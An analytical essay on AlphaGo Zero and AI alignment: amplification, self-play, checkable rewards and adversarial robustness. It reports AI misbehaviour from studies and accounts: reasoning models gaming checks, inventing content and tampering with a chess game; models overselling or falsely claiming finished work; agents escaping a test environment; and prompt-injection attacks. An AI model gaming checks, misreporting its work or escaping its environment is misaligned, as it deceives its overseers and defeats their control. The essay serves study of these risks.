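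This evidence shows what companies chose to build, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because nobody spent comparable sums on a system trained only on formal proofs and scientific measurements. Companies can also recover the cost of general models by selling them for other work, while a pure prover has few customers. In May, the computer scientist Cal Newport told Marcus that the future of AI mathematics was probably smaller, cheaper language models tuned for the subject and combined with more elaborate software. That may still happen as costs begin to matter more. But these would also be language models, so they would not be STEM AI even if Newport is right.

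The proofs themselves offer a better prospect for STEM AI. AlphaProof needed human text partly because formal proofs were scarce. They no longer are. Understanding AI estimates that the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof exceed all the Lean code that people have written. A formal proof contains very little about human psychology, even when a model trained on human text wrote it. Somebody could now try training a prover on formal proofs alone, which would teach it techniques that people discovered without teaching it much about people.

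Whether that would be worth doing depends on the safety argument. The mathematical results make the risk that Kumar and Garrabrant described more pressing, because the best technical systems now have extensive models of people. They also have knowledge of computers and networks, which AlphaGo Zero lacked. ETV Bharat mentions that in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

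Hubinger's doubts about STEM AI also remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Making better AI consists of mathematics and engineering, so a system that had never read about people could do much of it, which is the loophole Hubinger pointed out in 2020. But a general model can at least work on alignment, which STEM AI, by design, could not.

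The independent audit is the part of the idea that has worked best, and it doesn't require an AI that knows nothing about people. Lean's checker applies fixed rules, so a prover can't persuade it to accept a bad proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic axioms, and that different programmers have written kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. In terms of the transport example, a prover that knows everything about its reviewers still can't raise the approval rate of its invalid proofs, provided the kernels have no bug it can exploit. For tasks with such a checker, people can trust a model's results even if the model understands human psychology.

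Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Nothing like Lean exists for checking a transport plan or the safety of a new drug. A Lean check also doesn't show why a theorem is true. A machine-generated draft of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge relied on a machine-written summary for the parts that Claude had worked out. He warned that his own account of them "might make zero sense". Lean's kernel never checked that summary, so anyone who learns the proof from it is trusting an explanation by a system that has also learned what people find convincing.

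## AlphaGo Zero as a model for training aligned AI

In October 2017, the same week that Yudkowsky presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a fast takeoff, Paul Christiano cited it in support of a plan for making AI safe. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he called it a proof of concept for "a promising alignment strategy". An AI is aligned in this sense if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Christiano hoped that a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's could make an aligned AI much more capable without changing what it tries to do.

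### Tree search and human judgement as amplifiers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. The rules of Go define a reward for the game, but a city choosing between two transit system designs has no equivalent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that each new result about a transit system's long-term health takes ten years to obtain. Developers often use a measure available sooner, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that maximises it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

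Christiano thought AlphaGo Zero offered a way to improve a system without writing such a reward. He called the program's tree search "amplification" because it uses a weak policy, the network, to find better moves than the network would choose alone. Training the network to produce those moves directly is called "distillation". In principle, the same loop works with any amplifier that improves the policy. In Christiano's proposal, a person replaces the tree search.

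| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | A network that suggests moves and estimates who will win | A model that answers questions |
| Amplification | Tree search calls the network 1,600 times | A person splits a question, gives the parts to copies of the model and combines their answers |
| Distillation | The network learns to predict the search's choice and the winner | The model learns to predict the combined answer |
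| Source of the goal | The rules of Go | The person's judgement about how to split questions and combine answers |

Both loops stop improving at a fixed point, where amplification no longer changes the policy's answers. Christiano hoped that a person who wants good outcomes and gets more and better help in each round would end up at a fixed point that is both very capable and aligned.

A puzzle with eight numbered boxes shows how ability grows. Each box contains a slip with the number of another box, and following the slips leads from 1 to 5, 3, 8, 2, 6, 4, 7 and back to 1. A person wants to know which box is eight steps from box 1, but can combine only two answers at a time.

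| Round | Question | Answers the person combines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two steps from box 1 | The slip in box 1 reads 5, and the slip in box 5 reads 3 | Box 3 |
| 2 | Four steps from box 1 | The model gives two steps from box 1 as box 3, and two steps from box 3 as box 2 | Box 2 |
| 3 | Eight steps from box 1 | The model gives four steps from box 1 as box 2, and four steps from box 2 as box 1 | Box 1 |

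Between rounds, the model is trained to answer the latest kind of question directly, for any starting box. The number of steps doubles each round, so six rounds are enough for 64 steps, even though the person only ever combines two answers.

Christiano and his co-authors trained models on a larger version of this puzzle, with up to 64 elements and a new random arrangement for each set of questions, and on four other tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure for splitting questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. They also used about twice as much computation per question.

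But in these experiments a short hand-written algorithm, not a person, split up the tasks, and every task had a definite answer and divided cleanly into parts. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. For the transit system, they imagine a person asking copies of the model about building costs, risks and the needs of particular groups of riders, and then deciding how much each should count. The method doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

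### What winning at Go can show about alignment

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can raise ability a very long way. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes its training as rounds of 25,000 games, each followed by distillation. At that rate, the three-day run had 196 rounds and the 40-day run 1,160. (Ord's own figure of 1,960 is a slip.)

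Christiano's plan also requires the system to stay aligned through all those rounds. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that no later round repairs, the chance of getting through 196 rounds without one would be 0.99<sup>196</sup>, or about 14%. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether later rounds repair earlier flaws.

In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, Alex Mennen (2018) thought one could separate a Go program's ability from its alignment. People usually measure Go programs only by their ability to win, which hides the difference. An aligned but weak program tries to win but loses to moderately skilled opponents, while a capable but misaligned one is very good at steering games towards something other than winning. Anyone could build the misaligned program by giving tree search a network that scores positions more or less arbitrarily.

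AlphaGo Zero can be slightly misaligned in this way. If its network mistakenly gives a bad position a high value, the search steers towards that position. But the search also evaluates the positions that follow, and their lower-than-predicted values help correct the mistake. Mennen concluded that search raises both ability and alignment, while distillation lowers both because the network copies the search imperfectly. Since the program improved overall, the gains must have been larger than the losses. Mennen advised accepting some loss of alignment during distillation in Christiano's method, as long as the next round of amplification would correct it.

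This refinement is useful, but it also shows why Go is an easy case. Winning is all that anyone wants from a Go program, so any flaw that matters eventually shows up in lost games. An AI that advises on transit could get better at everything its overseer checks while slowly giving less weight to riders nobody asks about, with no result to correct it. AlphaGo Zero therefore cannot show that alignment survives when a system could become more capable but less aligned without anyone noticing, which is the case Christiano's plan is meant to address.

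A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that every simulated game of Go has a winner, but a model that consults copies of itself during amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his method in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running the experiments.

Christiano had also warned in the post that the amplifier could not just be tree search with a simple real-world goal, because this "wouldn't preserve alignment". When one reader asked how he knew, another answered that tree search maximises whatever formula it is given, and that strong enough optimisation of an imperfect formula leads away from what people want. For example, if a city asked for the bus timetable with the shortest average wait at stops, a shallow search might add buses on busy routes. A deeper search might close the quiet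 routes, where people wait longest, which would lower the average but leave those riders without a bus. Christiano thought it was better to let a well-meaning system "think longer", since this might make it both smarter and more aligned.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to build such an amplifier. He wrote up his objections in March 2018, and MIRI published them, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

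He thought AlphaGo was a poor model for the plan because people understand why tree search improves its play. The "crisp formal loss function" at the end, which depends on who won, keeps the whole system aimed at winning. Christiano's method removes that function by design.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an imaginary Go network that has no tree search but plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Somebody trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it for 200 more, and trains another network to copy the result. If the original stops improving after a while, the copies stop at the same level, even though the original played to win, and they have no outside measure of how well they are playing. Without an outside score, amplification can bring out only the ability that the starting system would reach by running longer.

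Christiano agreed that his method could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He didn't consider this a serious limit, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

Yudkowsky next objected to those short times. Christiano had described a system of people who each work for a single day and pass messages on, none of whom sees the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He thought they would either fail or carry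 out the steps of a program that none of them understood. The man in Searle's room cannot order the dish he likes in Chinese, and in the second case the workers' good intentions would likewise make no difference to the result.

Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system made of aligned parts would be aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that had no harmful pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He accepted that aligned workers could still carry out a harmful search by accident, which would put him "back to square one". He thought that whether they could avoid this while solving hard problems depended on how far mental work can be divided, and he wanted to settle that question by experiment.

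Whether this approach works may depend on how much time each worker gets. In the discussion below the article, one reader found it plausible that large teams of scientists could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress if each had a week, but not if each had ten minutes. A week is long enough to learn what earlier workers found and add something to it. With ten minutes, the knowledge would have to be spread across people who each hold only a fragment. Christiano asked for an example of knowledge that could not be divided like this, and argued that anything people can write down formally can be divided. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said he was happy with the progress but that it was "much slower than I had hoped".

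Their remaining disagreement was about distillation. Yudkowsky saw special promise in the plan's idea that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as well aligned as that person. But he thought perfect imitation was harder than superhuman performance. It would be harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar could not tell from those of Shusaku, a famous Japanese master, than to build one that beats him. An imperfect imitation could also have harmful extra behavior that nobody checks for. It is easy to test that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to be sure it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals.

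Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said he did not depend on it. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect each weaker model's reasoning, and to look for situations in which the model might behave very badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that if someone proved either impossible, he would be largely convinced he was "doomed". The safeguards also had to add little overhead, because he thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

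Yudkowsky concluded that the plan would not work unless somebody already had an aligned superintelligence, though he also recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but thought most of them would also affect MIRI's own research. His replies are a reasonable defence of a research programme, but Yudkowsky had the better argument about AlphaGo Zero, because Christiano's method has to do without the feature that keeps AlphaGo Zero playing to win.

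### Amplification in language models

Reasoning models revived interest in the loop. Ord suggested in 2025 that a company could let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers without the hidden reasoning, and repeat. He thought this might greatly speed up AI progress, but wrote that it was "not at all clear whether this would work". It might soon plateau, or work only in subjects like mathematics and programming.

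One obstacle is that language models have no amplifier as reliable as tree search in Go. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Eric Jang contrasts tree search, which gives the network a better action to imitate at every move, with simple reinforcement learning on a language model, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text the model writes) led to the right answer. When a program checks the answer, the model has an outside score, which makes this kind of training more like AlphaGo Zero than like Christiano's plan.

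*Cogito v1 Preview* (April 2025), from the small company Deep Cogito, introduced language models trained by "iterated distillation and amplification", a name taken from Christiano's plan. It cited AlphaGo as an inspiration and called the method an alignment strategy. The company reported that its models beat others of the same size on most standard benchmarks, but these measured only ability. The amplification came from extra computation, such as longer reasoning, checking answers and sampling several of them, with no person directing the process. The method kept the part of Christiano's plan that raises ability but left out the human judgement that was supposed to preserve alignment.

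*ReSAIL* (2026) trained language-model agents repeatedly on their own experience and found that this "does not guarantee sustained improvement", even in ability. A modified method sustained the gains, but over only three cycles.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether a model's character survives repeated training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew in only 12. But when they kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers over the original model's, traits could grow reliably, sometimes to an extreme.

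Roe and colleagues take the fading as good news because they were worried about harmful traits. It is less welcome for Christiano's plan, because alignment is also lost when good traits fade. AlphaGo Zero kept training one network instead of starting afresh, and traits grew in the experiments that did the same. However, the experiments had no amplification step, so they test whether copying preserves a model's character but not whether a human overseer could repair the damage between rounds.

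The human side of the idea has continued mainly as "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes it as a line of research and presents a related method, debate, as especially promising. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person decides between them.

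*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a single step of such amplification at Google DeepMind. An AI checker and human raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and letting them decide those raised total accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the AI had found.

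Raters trusted the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quotations. As they got better at the task with practice, even this evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Tree search kept improving AlphaGo Zero's moves for hundreds of rounds without anyone redesigning it, but an amplifier that includes people may need adjusting each time the people or the model changes.

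## What happened when the training method left the board

Christiano hoped to keep AlphaGo Zero's training loop but replace tree search with people. Other researchers stayed closer to the original program and changed the task. Both sides of the risk debate had assumed that some property of the Go programs would carry over to other tasks, and these researchers' results test that assumption. Yudkowsky thought the speed of learning would carry over, while people who hoped for tools and services thought the program's confinement to its task would.

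Go was easy to learn and AlphaZero was easy to contain because the program had the exact rules, it played one fixed game, a computer could score the result, and the program could do nothing except make moves. Researchers have since built systems that lack one or more of these conditions.

### Learning the rules

AlphaZero looked ahead with a perfect simulator. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, had to learn its own. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the program into three functions:

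$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns what the program has seen so far, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network did for board positions. To evaluate a move and a reply, the program applies $h$ once and $g$ twice, then applies $f$ to the result. The tree search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's.

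MuZero trains on games it has played. For each position, it predicts five steps ahead, and training reduces the difference between these predictions and the rewards, results and search probabilities from the game. The hidden state only has to help predict what matters for choosing a move, so it doesn't have to look like a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and in Go it became slightly stronger with less computation per position. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of them.

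Errors in MuZero's learned model, which should make its search less reliable, had little effect in Go. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet its learned model still did as well as a perfect one when the team allowed ten seconds. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

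MuZero does not need to be given the rules, but it still needed a computer to run each practice game, return the next position and report the score. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames of play per game. A version that made better use of old games needed 200 million, but its median human-normalised score was lower, at 731%. EfficientZero, the program that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about in 2021, later adapted MuZero to learn from about two hours of play.

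MuZero also weakens one argument for confinement. Eigil Rischel's case that AlphaGo Zero would never try to manipulate people relied on its search containing only what the rules of Go define. MuZero's search uses hidden states learned in training, which represent whatever helps predict rewards. If a person's reactions affected the reward, training would favour hidden states that represented that person. Each MuZero network was trained on only one game, so MuZero stayed as harmless as AlphaZero, but its safety came from its training data rather than from rules built into the search.

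### Practising on questions with checkable answers

A language model has no fixed game, but it can practise on many separate problems if a program can mark the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason this way. DeepSeek started from a language model trained on web pages and e-books, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the code on test cases, and gave each answer a reward $r_i$. Training then used the "advantage" of each answer over the rest of its group:

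$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It learned to write longer answers, check its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples to imitate at this stage. The run produced about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

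But R1-Zero, like AlphaProof, needed a starting model that could already solve some problems. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. R1-Zero's starting model got 15.6% of the competition questions right, an ability it had learned from text. DeepSeek notes that the text contained many worked solutions, including some that OpenAI's models had written.

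DeepSeek also gave up Monte Carlo tree search, which it had tried early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, explains that the search needs a detailed value model, and that this model was so hard to train that the system could not keep improving through search. Language also has far more possibilities to search than Go. There are at most about 47 million possible sequences of three moves in Go, but 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences of three tokens for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and three tokens may be only two words.

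Tree search can work for language models in easier conditions. *DeepSearch* (2025) used it in training a model with 1.5 billion weights, while DeepSeek started from one with 671 billion. The small model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size, and its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than longer training without search.

AlphaGo Zero also supplied its own opponent, so it never ran out of practice. *Absolute Zero* (2025) comes closer to this than R1-Zero, because the language model writes its own problems. It proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs them. The computer rejects programs that fail to run, do something unsafe or give different outputs on different runs. From a valid program the system can make three kinds of question:

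- Given the program and the input, what is the output?
- Given the program and the output, what input would produce it?
- Given some inputs and outputs, what program connects them?

For example, the model might propose a program that reverses a list and removes the first item. With the input 1, 2, 3, the output is 2, 1. The model can then practise predicting that output, and the code interpreter can check the answer without human help, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game. "Zero" refers to the practice problems, since the system still starts from a pretrained language model. It can practise only what a short program can test, which includes a great deal of logic but not whether an essay is persuasive.

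### Where the gains shrink

DeepSeek's results were less impressive on tasks that are slow to check. Its finished model, R1, solved 49.2% of the problems on a standard software engineering test, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. The company says R1 was no great improvement on its earlier model in this area, because software tests take so long that it had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks.

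Suppose checking an answer takes one second in mathematics and 20 minutes in software. One machine could check 5.3 million mathematics answers in about two months, but the same number of software answers would take it about 200 years. With 10,000 machines, the software checks would take a little over a week. Slow checking is therefore mainly a problem of cost. As of late 2026, the leading models carry out long programming tasks as agents.

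More computing power does not help when there is no reliable way to check a model's answers. For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its score as the reward. It included this reward only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step run, because longer training with it could lead to "reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work. DeepSeek still regards training by trial and error alone as an open problem for tasks without a reliable check.

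A flawed check can also cause harm beyond the task it grades. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested how often models score well by doing something nobody intended. In one of their eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program looks only at the answers' format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a customer service model can ask friendly customers for ratings more often than it asks angry ones.

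They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rate of such behaviour rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%, with a 56% rise for the DeepSeek pair. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others, and the models had trained largely on mathematics and code. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Telling models not to exploit a flaw, or letting them give up, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

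Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in everyday use. Models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The evidence is one person's experience, not a measurement, but the pattern is what one would expect if training rewards work that looks finished and nobody can check it thoroughly.

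### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo and its successors, thinks the method can go much further. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI will learn to act in the world largely by trial and error. Their case has five steps:

1. A model that only imitates people cannot discover what no person knows, and good human data is running out.
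2. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data, which improves as the agent does.
3. The world is full of measurable results that can serve as rewards, such as costs, exam marks and carbon dioxide levels.
4. A neural network can combine these measures into a reward that fits what a user asks for.
5. Agents can therefore learn open-ended tasks from experience that continues for months or years.

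Silver and Sutton accept that earlier agents mastered games and other simulations but "did not leap the gap" to real problems with many loosely defined rewards. Language models were more general, so researchers largely turned away from learning by experience. Silver and Sutton want to combine that generality with AlphaZero's ability to find things out for itself. Their best example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, though formal proof is a closed task.

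Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on a distinction between judging an action in advance and measuring its result. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already appreciate, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it actually tasted. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on measured results "grounded", and think that AI trained on expert ratings cannot get far beyond the experts.

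For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to increase this reward, while the user's satisfaction gradually changes how much each measure counts. If the agent pushes the user to exercise so much that it hurts, the user complains and the reward changes. The agent also learns a model of the world that predicts how its advice will affect the user's heart rate and what the user will say next.

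An agent that predicts what the user will say creates the same risk as a route planner that accounts for drivers' reactions. The agent could earn more reward by giving advice that keeps the user satisfied than by giving advice that works. The reward also comes from a neural network, and DeepSeek found such rewards easier to exploit than fixed rules.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents that resemble MuZero more than language models. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects failures from badly specified goals to return in force, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than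 ordinary language.

Silver and Sutton answer part of this in advance. They say people could correct a bad reward step by step, as soon as they showed concern, long before a machine told to make paper clips had used up the Earth's resources. They admit this isn't guaranteed to work. They also say people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents may be harder to understand when they stop thinking in human terms. Both problems would make it harder to notice a bad reward in time, so correction is least dependable for these agents, which need it most.

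Their paper also contains an argument against a fast takeoff. Learning from the physical world takes as long as the events themselves, and Silver and Sutton suggest that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement. Even a drug designed by an AI, for example, still needs trials. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed have since argued that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so agents must keep learning from the world itself. If so, no system could learn medicine or politics in three days of self-play, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. But this limit would slow AI research much less, because most of its experiments run on computers.

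Silver and Sutton have both started companies to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver left DeepMind to build a superintelligence that never stops learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*, values the company at $5 billion, but that figure reflects investors' hopes. Mathematical results from 2026 support half of the argument. Models trained partly by trial and error went beyond what people knew, but they all still relied on human text.

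### The same goal in AlphaZero and in a general agent

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some reasoning models, when asked to beat a strong chess engine, tampered with the game instead of playing it. AlphaZero also had the goal of winning, but it never tampered with a game.

| | AlphaZero | A general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Win at chess | Win at chess |
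| Possible actions | Legal moves | Anything its access to the computer allows |
| Knowledge | Positions, moves and results | Chess, computers and people |
| Influence on how the result is recorded | None, except by playing | Possibly some |

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of beating the engine by playing and a 60% chance of producing a recorded win by interfering with the game. If only the recorded result counts, interfering is 60 times as likely to succeed. In the same hopeless position, AlphaZero would keep searching for the best move, because its search includes only legal moves.

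A narrow goal was therefore not enough to confine these models. Jebari and Lundborg had argued that AlphaZero's desire to win could produce only further desires about the board, but a general agent asked to win at chess took actions that had nothing to do with the game.

The result is still far from Minsky's resource-hungry chess machine. Only some of the models tampered, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the study as a single toy setting. Taking a shortcut to one result does not show that the models wanted power or would resist being switched off. Some may have read the request as permission to win by any means. A person might also take a badly worded instruction literally, but most people asked to beat someone at chess would know what was meant.

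Developers can restore much of AlphaZero's confinement by giving a model an interface that accepts only legal moves. The model would still know about computers, but it could do little with that knowledge. This restriction doesn't make the model less useful for chess, but people use programming agents because the agents can freely change files and run commands.

### How superhuman the Go programs were

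Both sides assumed that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman, and at ordinary Go it was. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, could withstand an opponent trained only to beat it.

They trained such an opponent, called an adversary, with a variation of AlphaZero's method. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights, so the team first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions that searched more before each move.

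The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

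Researchers trained a second adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

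The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied its games and used the same trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

The weakness shows a limit of self-play, which corrects only mistakes that affect the games a program plays against itself. If neither copy of KataGo ever tries to capture a ring, neither loses a game by misjudging one. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until another AI found it. Yudkowsky's phrase for AlphaGo after its loss to Lee Sedol, "superhuman with bugs", also fits KataGo well.

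KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions in December 2022. The new version soon beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the latest KataGo. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual design caused the weakness.

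| Program | Search steps per move | Win rate of a newly trained ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments by the research institute FAR.AI. The win rates do not fall steadily from one version to the next, partly because the team trained some adversaries for longer than others.

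All three defences made attacks harder but failed against new adversaries. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, then beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary used no rings but got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps. Search and practice against known attacks therefore help considerably, but KataGo did not learn the general lesson about rings that a beginner can learn in a few minutes.

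Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause. According to its training site, KataGo officially began supporting transformers in July 2026 and added them to its training run in August. They are stronger than its earlier networks, but the 2024 experiment with a transformer gives little reason to expect that a new design alone will remove the weakness.

A reliable system should be easy to build in Go, where the attacker can only make legal moves and the defender is far stronger than any person at normal play. Language models face a much wider range of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses a contest similar to the nine rounds in Go, in which one model tries to plant harmful instructions in the material another model reads, and the second learns to ignore them. The defending model became steadily better at resisting attacks from outside its training, and it did best when the attacker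 kept learning too. It generalised better than KataGo, but the tests measure resistance to a set of existing attacks. The defences in Go also resisted existing attacks, but failed against newly trained attackers.
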